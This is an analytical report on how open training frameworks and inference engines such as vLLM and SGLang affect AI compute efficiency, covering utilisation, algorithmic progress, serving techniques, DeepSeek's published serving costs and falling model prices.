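The Swiss team used almost twice as much compute to train Apertus as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Apertus scores well below V3 on common tests of knowledge and mathematics. Some of that gap comes from the team's choice to respect website owners' requests not to use their text, even for pages collected before the requests were made. The rest presumably comes from differences in model design, data and post-training, which users of Megatron-LM choose for themselves.

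Chinese labs mix private and public software. DeepSeek keeps its training framework private, but Tencent trained its Hunyuan model with an improved version of DeepSeek's public library DeepEP. Z.ai used slime, a public framework that connects Megatron to the SGLang inference engine, for the reinforcement learning of its GLM-4.5 model in 2025. Released code probably saved these companies months of work on particular components, but they already had large clusters and good engineers and would most likely have trained large models anyway.

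Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and with a great many chips it got close to the frontier by late 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a single scale of capability, on which xAI's Grok 4 scored 2.51 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so xAI was roughly three months behind.

xAI's documentation for its first model, Grok-1, describes a custom training system built on JAX and Rust. xAI benefited from open software, since JAX is free code from Google and Rust is a free programming language, but both are general-purpose tools, and xAI wrote the training system itself. It could afford both the engineers and the chips. Developers that can afford neither most need a complete released framework, and none of them has come near the frontier.

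### The limit on savings from utilisation

The time a training run takes is

chip-hours = operations needed / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Better infrastructure code mainly raises utilisation. An increase from 20% to 50% lets each chip do 2.5 times as much work, and even perfect software, at 100%, would allow only five times as much.

A developer that starts with higher chip utilization has less to gain. Marin's 21.5% could rise by a factor of at most 4.7, and EleutherAI's 38% could have risen by a factor of at most 2.7. Nobody reaches 100%, because chips have to wait for data and for each other. The 57.4% that Google reached with the small Olmo 3 model is closer to what a very good team can hope for.

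Even a limited gain in utilization can save a lot of money. A company that raises the utilization of 10,000 chips from 20% to 50% gets the output of 15,000 more chips, which would cost about $260 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Labs that can't buy more chips, including many Chinese labs, would therefore care about such software more than you'd expect from a modest 2.5-fold gain.

Only a developer that would otherwise be at 20% gains the full factor of 2.5. Switching from one good public framework to another brings a smaller gain. Nvidia's generalized tensor parallelism, for example, was at most 1.55 times as fast as Nvidia's earlier code for sharded training.

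Smaller number formats also save money by raising a chip's peak speed. In theory, going from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic quadruples that speed. Together with the rise in utilisation, this would make training ten times cheaper, but developers can't keep halving the number of bits.

### Gains from better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the first term in the formula, the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to cover better training data as well as better algorithms. For example, in March 2022 DeepMind published the scaling laws behind its Chinchilla model, which indicated that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Cottier calculated from the new laws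 that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, would do as well with a third of the operations.

That one paper was therefore worth more than raising utilisation from 20% to 50%. It also made the engineering easier, since a 15-billion-parameter model needs to be split among far fewer chips. Anyone could apply its findings with their existing software.

Ho and colleagues estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model, C, and related it to the operations used in training, F:

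C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a model improves when its developer uses more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

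The estimate is very uncertain. The result ranges from 1 to 50 across the three generations, mostly because they give different values of k, and Ho and colleagues are themselves suspicious of the value from Llama 3.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the rate at two to six times a year. At the other end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how cheaply later developers matched a given level of ability between 2023 and 2025, and arrives at 16 to 60 times a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.)

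A comment on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objects that the high figure comes mainly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Later developers could easily match such models with less compute. This seems right as a criticism of the average, but it also describes a follower's situation, since a follower can copy the result without repeating the wasted compute.

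The table converts these rates into the time that algorithmic progress takes to match the savings from utilisation.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Time to match a rise from 20% to 50% | Time to match a rise from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end) | 16 months | 28 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 6 months | 11 months |
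| 16-fold (MIRI, low end) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high end) | 3 months | 5 months |

On the central estimate, a developer with mediocre software and current algorithms matches one with excellent software and algorithms from six months ago. If the gap in algorithms grows beyond six months, the first developer pulls ahead, because raising utilisation from 20% to 50% is a one-time gain.

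Evidence from inside a frontier lab supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

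Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but 机器之心 reports that their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5. The improvement came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but faster pretraining software would not have contributed to the gain.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it wants regulators to rely less on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its claim also covers only "most" Claude models, which leaves room for the largest ones to have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Even a frontier run of just under 10²⁶ operations would be about 40 times as large as Marin's, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Most groups that depend on free code still can't get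 the chips for such a run, and the algorithms that make it worthwhile are mostly private.

These comparisons understate the code's value because infrastructure and algorithms are not entirely separate. Ho and colleagues count operations, so they credit the savings from mixture-of-experts models to algorithms. But a developer can't get those savings without software that moves tokens between experts quickly, such as DeepEP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to test new ideas. If experiments take up about 80% of a lab's compute, as Lambert's sources estimate, software that makes every chip 2.5 times as productive also lets the lab run 2.5 times as many experiments.

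## How open inference engines work

A developer trains a model once but may run it for millions of people, so efficient inference software saves compute for as long as the model is in use. The main open engines, vLLM and SGLang, combine several efficiency methods, most of them published by 2024.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

The speed of prefill, which reads the prompt, depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The speed of decode, which produces the answer token by token, depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory.

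A model with 32 billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of them to produce one token. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak memory speed of Nvidia's H200 as 4.8 terabytes a second. Each token therefore takes at least 13 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 75 tokens a second. Prefill is much more efficient because the chip reads the weights once and applies them to many prompt tokens.

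A chip can also read the weights once to decode for many users. Each weight needs a multiplication and an addition per token, which is one operation per byte for 16-bit weights. DeepSeek reports that its attention kernel on an H800 reached 580 trillion operations a second when limited by arithmetic and 3 terabytes a second when limited by memory. At those speeds, the chip can do about 190 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs roughly 200 requests at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

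The KV cache makes this difficult, because each request needs its own. Its size in bytes is

tokens × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares three open-weight models that store 16-bit numbers. The last column applies the paper's figures to one long conversation.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer for each token | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
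|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 2,048 | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 2,048 | 516 KB | 66 GB |

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Even if the weights took up no space, it could hold only two such conversations with Llama, or 15 with DeepSeek-V3.

How much time each phase takes depends on the workload. Arif and colleagues studied a set of reasoning questions in which most prompts had 50 to 150 tokens but 45% of answers had more than 5,000. On that kind of work, the chips spent over 99% of their time on decode. Agents that repeatedly call tools have the opposite pattern, because each call sends a long, growing history back to the model.

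### Filling the batch

The simplest way to serve many users is to run requests in a batch until every answer is complete. If one answer has 50 tokens and another has 2,000, the first request's place in the batch goes unused for 1,950 steps while new users wait. Continuous batching, which a research system called Orca introduced in 2022, removes finished requests and adds waiting ones after every step.

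A new request with a long prompt can still delay other users' answers while the chip processes the prompt. Current engines therefore split long prompts into chunks and process each chunk alongside decode steps for other requests.

Memory was the next obstacle. Early engines stored each request's KV cache in one continuous block and reserved enough space for the longest possible answer. A request that used 300 of its 2,048 reserved token slots wasted 85% of them. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that existing systems used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory for actual tokens.

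vLLM uses an idea from operating systems. It divides memory into small blocks that each hold, say, 16 tokens, assigns them as an answer grows, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. A 300-token request then takes 19 blocks and leaves space for only four tokens unused. Because more requests fit into memory, vLLM produced two to four times as many tokens as earlier systems at the same response time.

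Even with paging, an engine can run out of memory. When Arif and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H200 with 10,000 requests at once, the cache filled almost immediately. The engine had to suspend some requests and later recompute their caches, which cancelled out the early gain in speed. They recommend limiting the number of simultaneous requests based on the free memory and the expected length of the answers.

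Newer models also need more than one kind of memory. In Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing cache. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the summaries take about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight chips, and the other 24 layers add about 27 kilobytes of cache per token. Many short chats mainly need space for summaries, while a few long ones mainly need cache. SGLang can allocate the two from opposite ends of one memory pool, so neither runs out while the pool still has free space.

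### Reusing earlier prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or the earlier part of a conversation. SGLang, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere introduced in January 2024, stores the caches from past requests in a tree, where each branch is a different continuation of a shared beginning. When a request arrives, the engine follows the tree as far as the text matches and processes only the rest. If 10,000 tokens of instructions are already cached and the user adds a 200-token question, the engine prefills 200 tokens instead of 10,200.

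The match has to start at the first token, because each token's cache entry depends on everything before it. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the engine can't reuse anything after it.

Kimi K3 complicates this because each new token overwrites the summary of the earlier text. Two requests with the same beginning can't share one summary, so SGLang keeps read-only copies in its tree and gives each request a private copy to change. Storing a copy for every token would take too much memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes saving one at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation is likely to resume, and optionally at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For other shared beginnings, vLLM can wait to save a copy until it has seen the same text twice.

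A service with many users soon has more old caches than its chips can hold, so DeepSeek moves them to solid-state drives. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company keeps the main part of each cache for at least 72 hours. A second part, which covers only the last 128 tokens, is useful for a few minutes, so DeepSeek stores it briefly in the servers' ordinary memory. If it expires, the engine reconstructs it approximately by reprocessing 128 tokens. An exact reconstruction would require reprocessing 128 tokens multiplied by the number of layers.

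DeepSeek found that this barely affects answer quality. But the reconstructed values depend on where the cached text ends, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers between runs, which is another obstacle to reproducing answers exactly.

### Faster attention

Attention compares each token with every earlier one and gives each pair a score. A 10,000-token prompt produces about 50 million scores for each attention head (one of several parallel comparisons) in each layer. A simple program writes all the scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back, which takes longer than calculating them.

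FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, avoids this. If zᵢ is a token's score and vᵢ is the information stored for that token, the output of attention is

Σ exp(zᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(zᵢ)

The kernel can build up both sums gradually, one block of tokens at a time. It loads each block into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, adds the block's contributions to the two running totals, and discards the scores. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the totals when necessary, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large to store. The result matches the slow method's, apart from rounding.

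Combining several steps in one kernel like this is called fusion, and engine developers now use it throughout a model. For example, DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of cache entries as it runs. LMSYS, the nonprofit that hosts SGLang, reports that a fused kernel for this step cut trips to main memory from five to two and ran more than ten times as fast as plain PyTorch code.

Faster kernels still have to read the cache, so developers also make it smaller. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses each token's keys and values from all the heads into one short vector, so V3 stores only 576 numbers per token per layer. Kimi K3 uses the same kind of compression in its 24 ordinary attention layers. By SGLang's calculation, each of those layers would need more than 40 times as much memory without it.

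Kernels written for separate keys and values don't suit this format, so DeepSeek wrote its own, FlashMLA, which reads the compressed cache in blocks of 64 tokens. For DeepSeek-V4, SGLang now uses a newer version that handles the most recent tokens and the compressed older ones in a single operation.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, shrinks the cache to 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 of V3's figure. Only four of its 40 layers generate a long-range cache, which the others reuse, and the model stores the cached numbers in a 4-bit format. A million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text.

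This saving comes from the model's design, so an engine can't provide it for a model trained differently. But engine developers still have to rewrite their code to benefit from it. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that ordinary paging no longer works for all of that model's layers, because they keep different amounts of text and their kernels need different memory layouts.

### Dividing the work among machines

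Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they run on the same machine. Mooncake, which Moonshot AI described in 2024, assigns them to separate groups of machines and stores caches in a shared pool made from the servers' ordinary memory and drives. An operator can then choose the number of chips for each phase separately. vLLM's developers tested a setup for Kimi K3 in which groups of eight chips handle prefill and pass the results to groups of 16 for decode. vLLM can also use Mooncake's pool as an extra cache. It compares the cached match in the pool with the one on its own chips and uses the longer one.

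However, the whole cache has to cross the network. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, transferring the cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes about 0.2 seconds with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 seconds with Llama 3.1 405B. A compressed cache therefore makes this division of work more practical, as well as saving memory.

Mixture-of-experts models also need to be divided by expert. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 32. To give each expert on average the roughly 200 tokens that keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, the engine needs about 6,400 tokens at each step. One machine can't hold that many long conversations, so expert parallelism spreads the experts over many machines and pools the tokens from all their users.

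DeepSeek's EPLB (expert parallelism load balancer) makes extra copies of the most popular experts and arranges them across chips to keep the load on the busiest chip as low as possible, because the other chips have to wait for it. If an expert receives three times the average number of tokens, splitting them among three copies on different chips gives each copy the average number. vLLM now offers this kind of balancing for Kimi K3.

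### Guessing several tokens at once

Even with these methods, a model still produces one token at a time, and large batches do little for a user with a single request. Speculative decoding helps by using a small, fast draft model to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because the chip has to read the weights anyway.

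The engine accepts a guessed token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. After a rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from an adjusted set of probabilities. This procedure preserves the large model's probabilities, so it doesn't make the answers worse.

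DeepSeek-V3 includes a small module that guesses one additional token per pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of its guesses were right. At 85% accuracy, each pass should yield 1.85 tokens on average, and they measured a 1.8-fold speedup.

Newer draft models propose more tokens at a time. DSpark, a design from DeepSeek, proposed seven for Kimi K3 and raised vLLM's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each pass yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens in programming but only 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict.

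The method is less useful on a busy server. With a large batch, the chip has little spare computing capacity, so checking wrong guesses slows other users' requests. DSpark also estimates how likely each guess is to be right, so an engine can skip checking the unlikely ones. vLLM's developers were still adding this feature in July 2026.

### One request in DeepSeek's system

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the overview that concluded its Open Source Week, describes how the company served V3 and R1 in early 2025. Suppose a user's new message to R1 brings a conversation to 5,000 tokens, and DeepSeek has already processed the first 4,000.

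The system first checks its disk cache for the conversation. Over one day, 56.3% of input tokens were already there. The cache for 4,000 tokens is about 280 megabytes. The 3FS file system can deliver more than 40 gibibytes a second to one machine at its peak, so loading that cache could take as little as 7 milliseconds.

A load balancer then picks a chip in a prefill group for the remaining 1,000 tokens. It tries to spread tokens and attention work evenly across the chips. The group has four machines with eight H800 chips each. Every chip handles attention for its own requests and holds nine experts per layer, so the group has room for all 256 experts plus 32 extra copies. The engine splits the batch in two, so the chips can calculate for one half while the network carries the other half's tokens to their experts.

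The request and its cache, now about 350 megabytes, move to a decode group of 18 machines. A second balancer evens out the number of requests and the cache memory across chips. Because the group has 144 chips, each holds only two of the 288 experts and copies per layer, plus one expert that processes every token. In each layer, the new token goes through attention, then to its eight chosen experts and back. The user sees 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer takes 45 to 50 seconds.

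DeepSeek's figures also show how the methods depend on one another. Each decode machine produced about 14,800 tokens a second. At 21 tokens a second per user, that is about 700 simultaneous answers per machine, or 88 per chip. With an average of 4,989 tokens in each conversation, the caches for those 88 answers would take up about 31 of an H800's 80 gigabytes. Caches the size of Llama's would need about 227 gigabytes, more than the chip has.

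With 88 answers per chip, the group processes about 12,700 tokens per step. Each copy of an expert receives about 350 of these tokens on average, or 175 from each half of the batch. That last figure is close to the roughly 200 needed to use the chip's arithmetic capacity well. DeepSeek could reach it only by combining compressed caches with a very large group of chips.

The network limits how fast each user receives tokens. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 32 tokens per chip in each half-batch, sending tokens to the experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer. Over two half-batches and 61 layers, that adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per output token, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. The estimate of 88 tokens per chip implies 44 in each half-batch, which would lower the limit to about 49. Long conversations, which require more attention computation, and imperfect use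 of the network probably explain much of the remaining gap.

In May 2025, two months after DeepSeek's overview, SGLang's developers built a similar system, running a DeepSeek model on 12 machines with separate prefill and decode groups and large-scale expert parallelism. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per machine, compared with DeepSeek's 73,700 and 14,800. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek counted cached input tokens and used H800 chips, while SGLang's test used H100s and 2,000-token prompts. Still, a good description and a few libraries were evidently enough for an experienced team to reproduce the design without DeepSeek's engine.

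### Who maintains the engines

vLLM began at Berkeley and now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which governs it as a neutral host. Much of the work comes from companies. In January 2026 its creators and core maintainers founded a start-up, Inferact, which they announced in Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Inferact Launched*. According to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, the project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and supports more than 1,000 model designs.

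SGLang has a similar arrangement. LMSYS hosts the code, and a start-up called RadixArk maintains it while building a commercial service on top, according to Pulse 2.0's *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding*. RadixArk's chief executive, Ying Sheng, also co-wrote the paper that introduced the rival vLLM. RadixArk and Inferact could both be tempted to keep their best improvements private, a concern Lambert raises about companies that sell training tools. So far Inferact has published at least some valuable work, including the DSpark draft model it trained for Kimi K3.

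Nvidia maintains its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, as well as Dynamo, which coordinates engines across many machines. It also supplies parts for the other two engines. vLLM runs Kimi K3's experts with TensorRT-LLM kernels in some setups, and it moves caches between machines with NIXL, Nvidia's transfer library.

These projects and the labs also use each other's code. DeepSeek built its own engine on vLLM, as it acknowledged in 2025, and vLLM and SGLang have since adopted DeepSeek's kernels. Moonshot AI published a prefill kernel for Kimi K3, and vLLM's developers adapted it to more chips. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then made the kernel faster on H100s, and within a day the vLLM team had tested his improvements on newer hardware and added them to the engine.

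### Support on release day

Getting an engine to run a new model design well can take weeks of engineering, so labs now involve engine developers before they publish the weights. For Kimi K3, SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot AI and Nvidia, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). They tested their launch settings on a public branch, a separate copy of the code, before the weights were available. vLLM's developers described their preparations on 22 July 2026, and both engines supported the model when the weights came out on 27 July.

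Engine developers gain support for a popular model this way, and other models can benefit too. vLLM's developers had to change the core of their cache software to reuse prompts with Kimi K3, and those changes now work for every model with a similar mix of layers.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, an outside check on an earlier launch, found that both engines ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro on Nvidia chips as soon as the model was public, and that most of the recommended setups worked without major problems.

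Release-day support can be less reliable on older hardware. One user reported on Hugging Face that the early vLLM version for Kimi K3 wouldn't run on H200 chips. Spreading the model over 32 chips instead of 16 should have cut the memory for weights on each chip from about 98 to 49 gigabytes, but actual use fell only from 130 to 127. The software probably copied a large part of the model to every chip instead of dividing it. SGLang loaded the same files with about 103 gigabytes per chip, so the weights were fine.

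## How far open engines have lowered the cost of running large models

An inference engine makes a model cheaper to run by getting more tokens out of each hour of chip time. For a machine that is kept busy,

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

Companies seldom publish both the speed and the cost of running their large models, but DeepSeek did so for V3 and R1 at the end of its Open Source Week.

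### DeepSeek's bill for one day

The figures cover the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, China time. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour, so a machine with eight of them costs $16 an hour. A decode machine produces 14,800 output tokens a second, or about 53 million an hour, which works out at $0.30 per million. A prefill machine handles 73,700 input tokens a second, at $0.06 per million.

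| | Tokens that day | Cost per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 608 billion | $0.060 | $36,670 |
| Output | 168 billion | $0.300 | $50,450 |
| Both | 776 billion | | $87,120 |

DeepSeek reached almost the same total, $87,072, by counting machines. It used 226.75 on average, each for 24 hours.

The low input cost depends heavily on caching, because 56.3% of input tokens were already stored on disk. Excluding those, each prefill machine processed about 32,200 tokens a second. At that speed, DeepSeek would have needed about 219 prefill machines instead of 95 to process all input tokens from scratch, and the total cost would have been 54% higher.

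If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, which is $474,955 more than the cost. DeepSeek reported a "profit margin" of 545% by dividing that profit by the cost. Companies usually divide profit by revenue instead, which gives a margin of about 85%.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower than the theoretical amount because V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave discounts at night. DeepSeek didn't publish what it earned, but 15.5% of the theoretical amount would have covered the cost of the chips. That cost excludes staff, research and training the models.

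### Matching DeepSeek with open code

In May 2025, SGLang's copy of DeepSeek's inference system ran on 96 rented H100 chips. LMSYS estimates that it cost $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

SGLang's developers also ran the model on the same chips using more conventional tensor parallelism across groups of 16. The new system was 5.2 times as fast at decode and up to 3.3 times as fast at prefill. At $2 per chip-hour, the faster decode lowers the cost of a million output tokens from about $1.04 to $0.20. Much of the gain came from spreading the experts over 72 chips, which left room in memory for batches four times as large. DeepSeek's released libraries contributed directly. For example, balancing the experts with EPLB made decode 2.5 times as fast.

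The test conditions favored SGLang, so its cost of $0.20 against $0.30 for DeepSeek's own engine doesn't show that it was cheaper. The test used much shorter conversations than DeepSeek's users had. Each user received about ten tokens a second, half of DeepSeek's speed, and slower service allows larger batches. The developers also tested prefill and decode separately, which left out any time one would spend waiting for the other, and they balanced the experts for the test data.

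In a closer comparison, using 4,000-token conversations, SGLang's decode speed was 6.6% lower than in DeepSeek's published performance records, which implies a cost of about $0.26 per million tokens. Even this test only simulated speculative decoding, using dummy calculations and an assumed success rate of 70%. vLLM, another open engine, later reached a similar speed on DeepSeek's models, a reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip. That works out to $0.25 per million tokens if an H200 also rented for $2 an hour.

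### Faster software on the same chips

Since then, public benchmarks have tracked how much engines improve on the same hardware. InferenceX, run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, repeatedly tests new versions of the engines. An operator can raise a chip's total output by serving each user more slowly, so InferenceX compares versions at the same speed per user.

The table uses results from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). Nvidia reported the GB300 result from MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own entries.

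| Model and chip | Software | Period | Output from the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, H200 | TensorRT-LLM | October 2025 to February 2026 | Unchanged |
| DeepSeek-R1, B200 | SGLang | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | Nvidia's software, tuned by the cloud company Nebius | Six months to April 2026 | Up to 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, B200 | vLLM | Six weeks to June 2026 | About 1.7 times |
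| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, AMD MI355X | SGLang | One month to late May 2026 | Over 100 times |

The gains are largest where the model or the chip is new. Patel and colleagues say the H200 result didn't change because the software was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. AMD's chip at first gave each user only one or two tokens a second, because many operations had no proper kernel and ran on slow general-purpose code. Its hundredfold gain is mostly due to that slow start. The 1.7-fold gain on the B200 is more typical of an engine that worked from the start.

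Some gains that engineers credit to software come from using less precise numbers. The first part of LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP*, published in June 2025, gave SGLang's decode speed as 7,583 tokens a second per chip. The second part, published in September, gave a speed of 13,386 with 8-bit numbers for attention and 4-bit for the experts. With the older 16-bit and 8-bit formats, the speed was 9,087, only 20% above June's.

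Good software can matter more than a newer chip. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf, Red Hat, which sells products based on vLLM, ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on B200 chips and beat the best result on the newer B300 by 50%.

Shan and colleagues estimate that by June 2026 a GB300 system could run DeepSeek-V4 Pro for $0.156 per million output tokens, at 50 tokens a second per user. That is about half of DeepSeek's $0.30, even though V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and the speed is more than twice what DeepSeek's users got in early 2025. Much of the improvement comes from the newer chips, because fast links join 72 of them. The estimate also uses SemiAnalysis's model of what a system costs to own, rather than a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

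The engines were still improving in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis added a test based on the work of AI agents, and developers used it to guide improvements they submitted to public projects. SemiAnalysis counted more than 70 of these improvements in the test's first months.

### The wider fall in prices

Prices for customers have fallen much faster than engines alone could explain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over about three years.

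In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. This is an extreme case, in which the price fell more than 80-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that prices may also be low because investors are covering AI companies' losses, in which case the cost of running the models has fallen less than prices have.

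Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much lower figure. Based on 21,024 list prices and a scale of model capability, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. Zhu's index of these prices didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

Epoch follows the best bargain at each moment, which matters to a customer who is always ready to switch models, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value. Zhu also tested whether the price per completed task had fallen and couldn't establish that it had. But that test included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of best bargains, so it doesn't contradict Epoch's result.

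### Engines, chips, smaller models and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, have gone furthest in separating the causes of falling prices. They estimate that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so prices should stay fairly close to the cost of the chips. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left a decline of about threefold a year. Cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins together would account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

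The threefold decline includes better engines, but also better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. No study among these isolates the engines' share.

At Epoch's rate, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years, or 11 halvings. Engines could account for roughly three to four of those halvings at most. vLLM's better use of memory raised output two to four times in 2023, and SGLang's copy of DeepSeek's system raised decode speed another 5.2 times. Together, these gains would have cut costs by a factor of 10 to 20 if they applied in full to every model. That estimate is probably too high, since the 5.2-fold gain was for one very large mixture-of-experts model and some companies must have had good engines before 2023. At Gundlach and colleagues' threefold annual rate, engines, model design, data and distillation combined would account for fewer than five halvings in three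 years.

The flat H200 result shows that engines also can't keep contributing to lower costs at that pace. When a new chip or model design arrives, engineers spend part of their effort regaining efficiency they had already achieved on older systems.

Better chips may account for more of the fall in running costs than Gundlach and colleagues' method suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes the effects of memory and the links between chips, which often limit inference. Adjusting for hardware by arithmetic speed alone therefore attributes some of the chips' improvement to software.

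Smaller models have contributed a lot to lowering costs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. A model that small needs far less memory and arithmetic per token, whatever engine runs it. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science test but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and they suggest distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons. They also found that the price of mid-range closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open models did not, which looks like the effect of competition.

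These shares will stay uncertain until companies publish more. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten.

### Who gains

Hosting firms gain most directly, because they can offer a very large model without writing an engine. Ant Group, for example, does this at scale, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes how it served DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's H20 chips at 5,700 output tokens a second per machine. SGLang's results also weaken Liang Wenfeng's argument that few other companies can run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does.

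DeepSeek can move machines to research at night, an advantage that no engine provides. On the day it described, this meant it needed 278 machines at the busiest time but only 227 on average. A host with the same traffic and no other use for its chips would have to pay for all 278 around the clock, which costs 23% more. The host's competitors can also download the same engine, so it can't expect to keep the engine's savings as profit for long.

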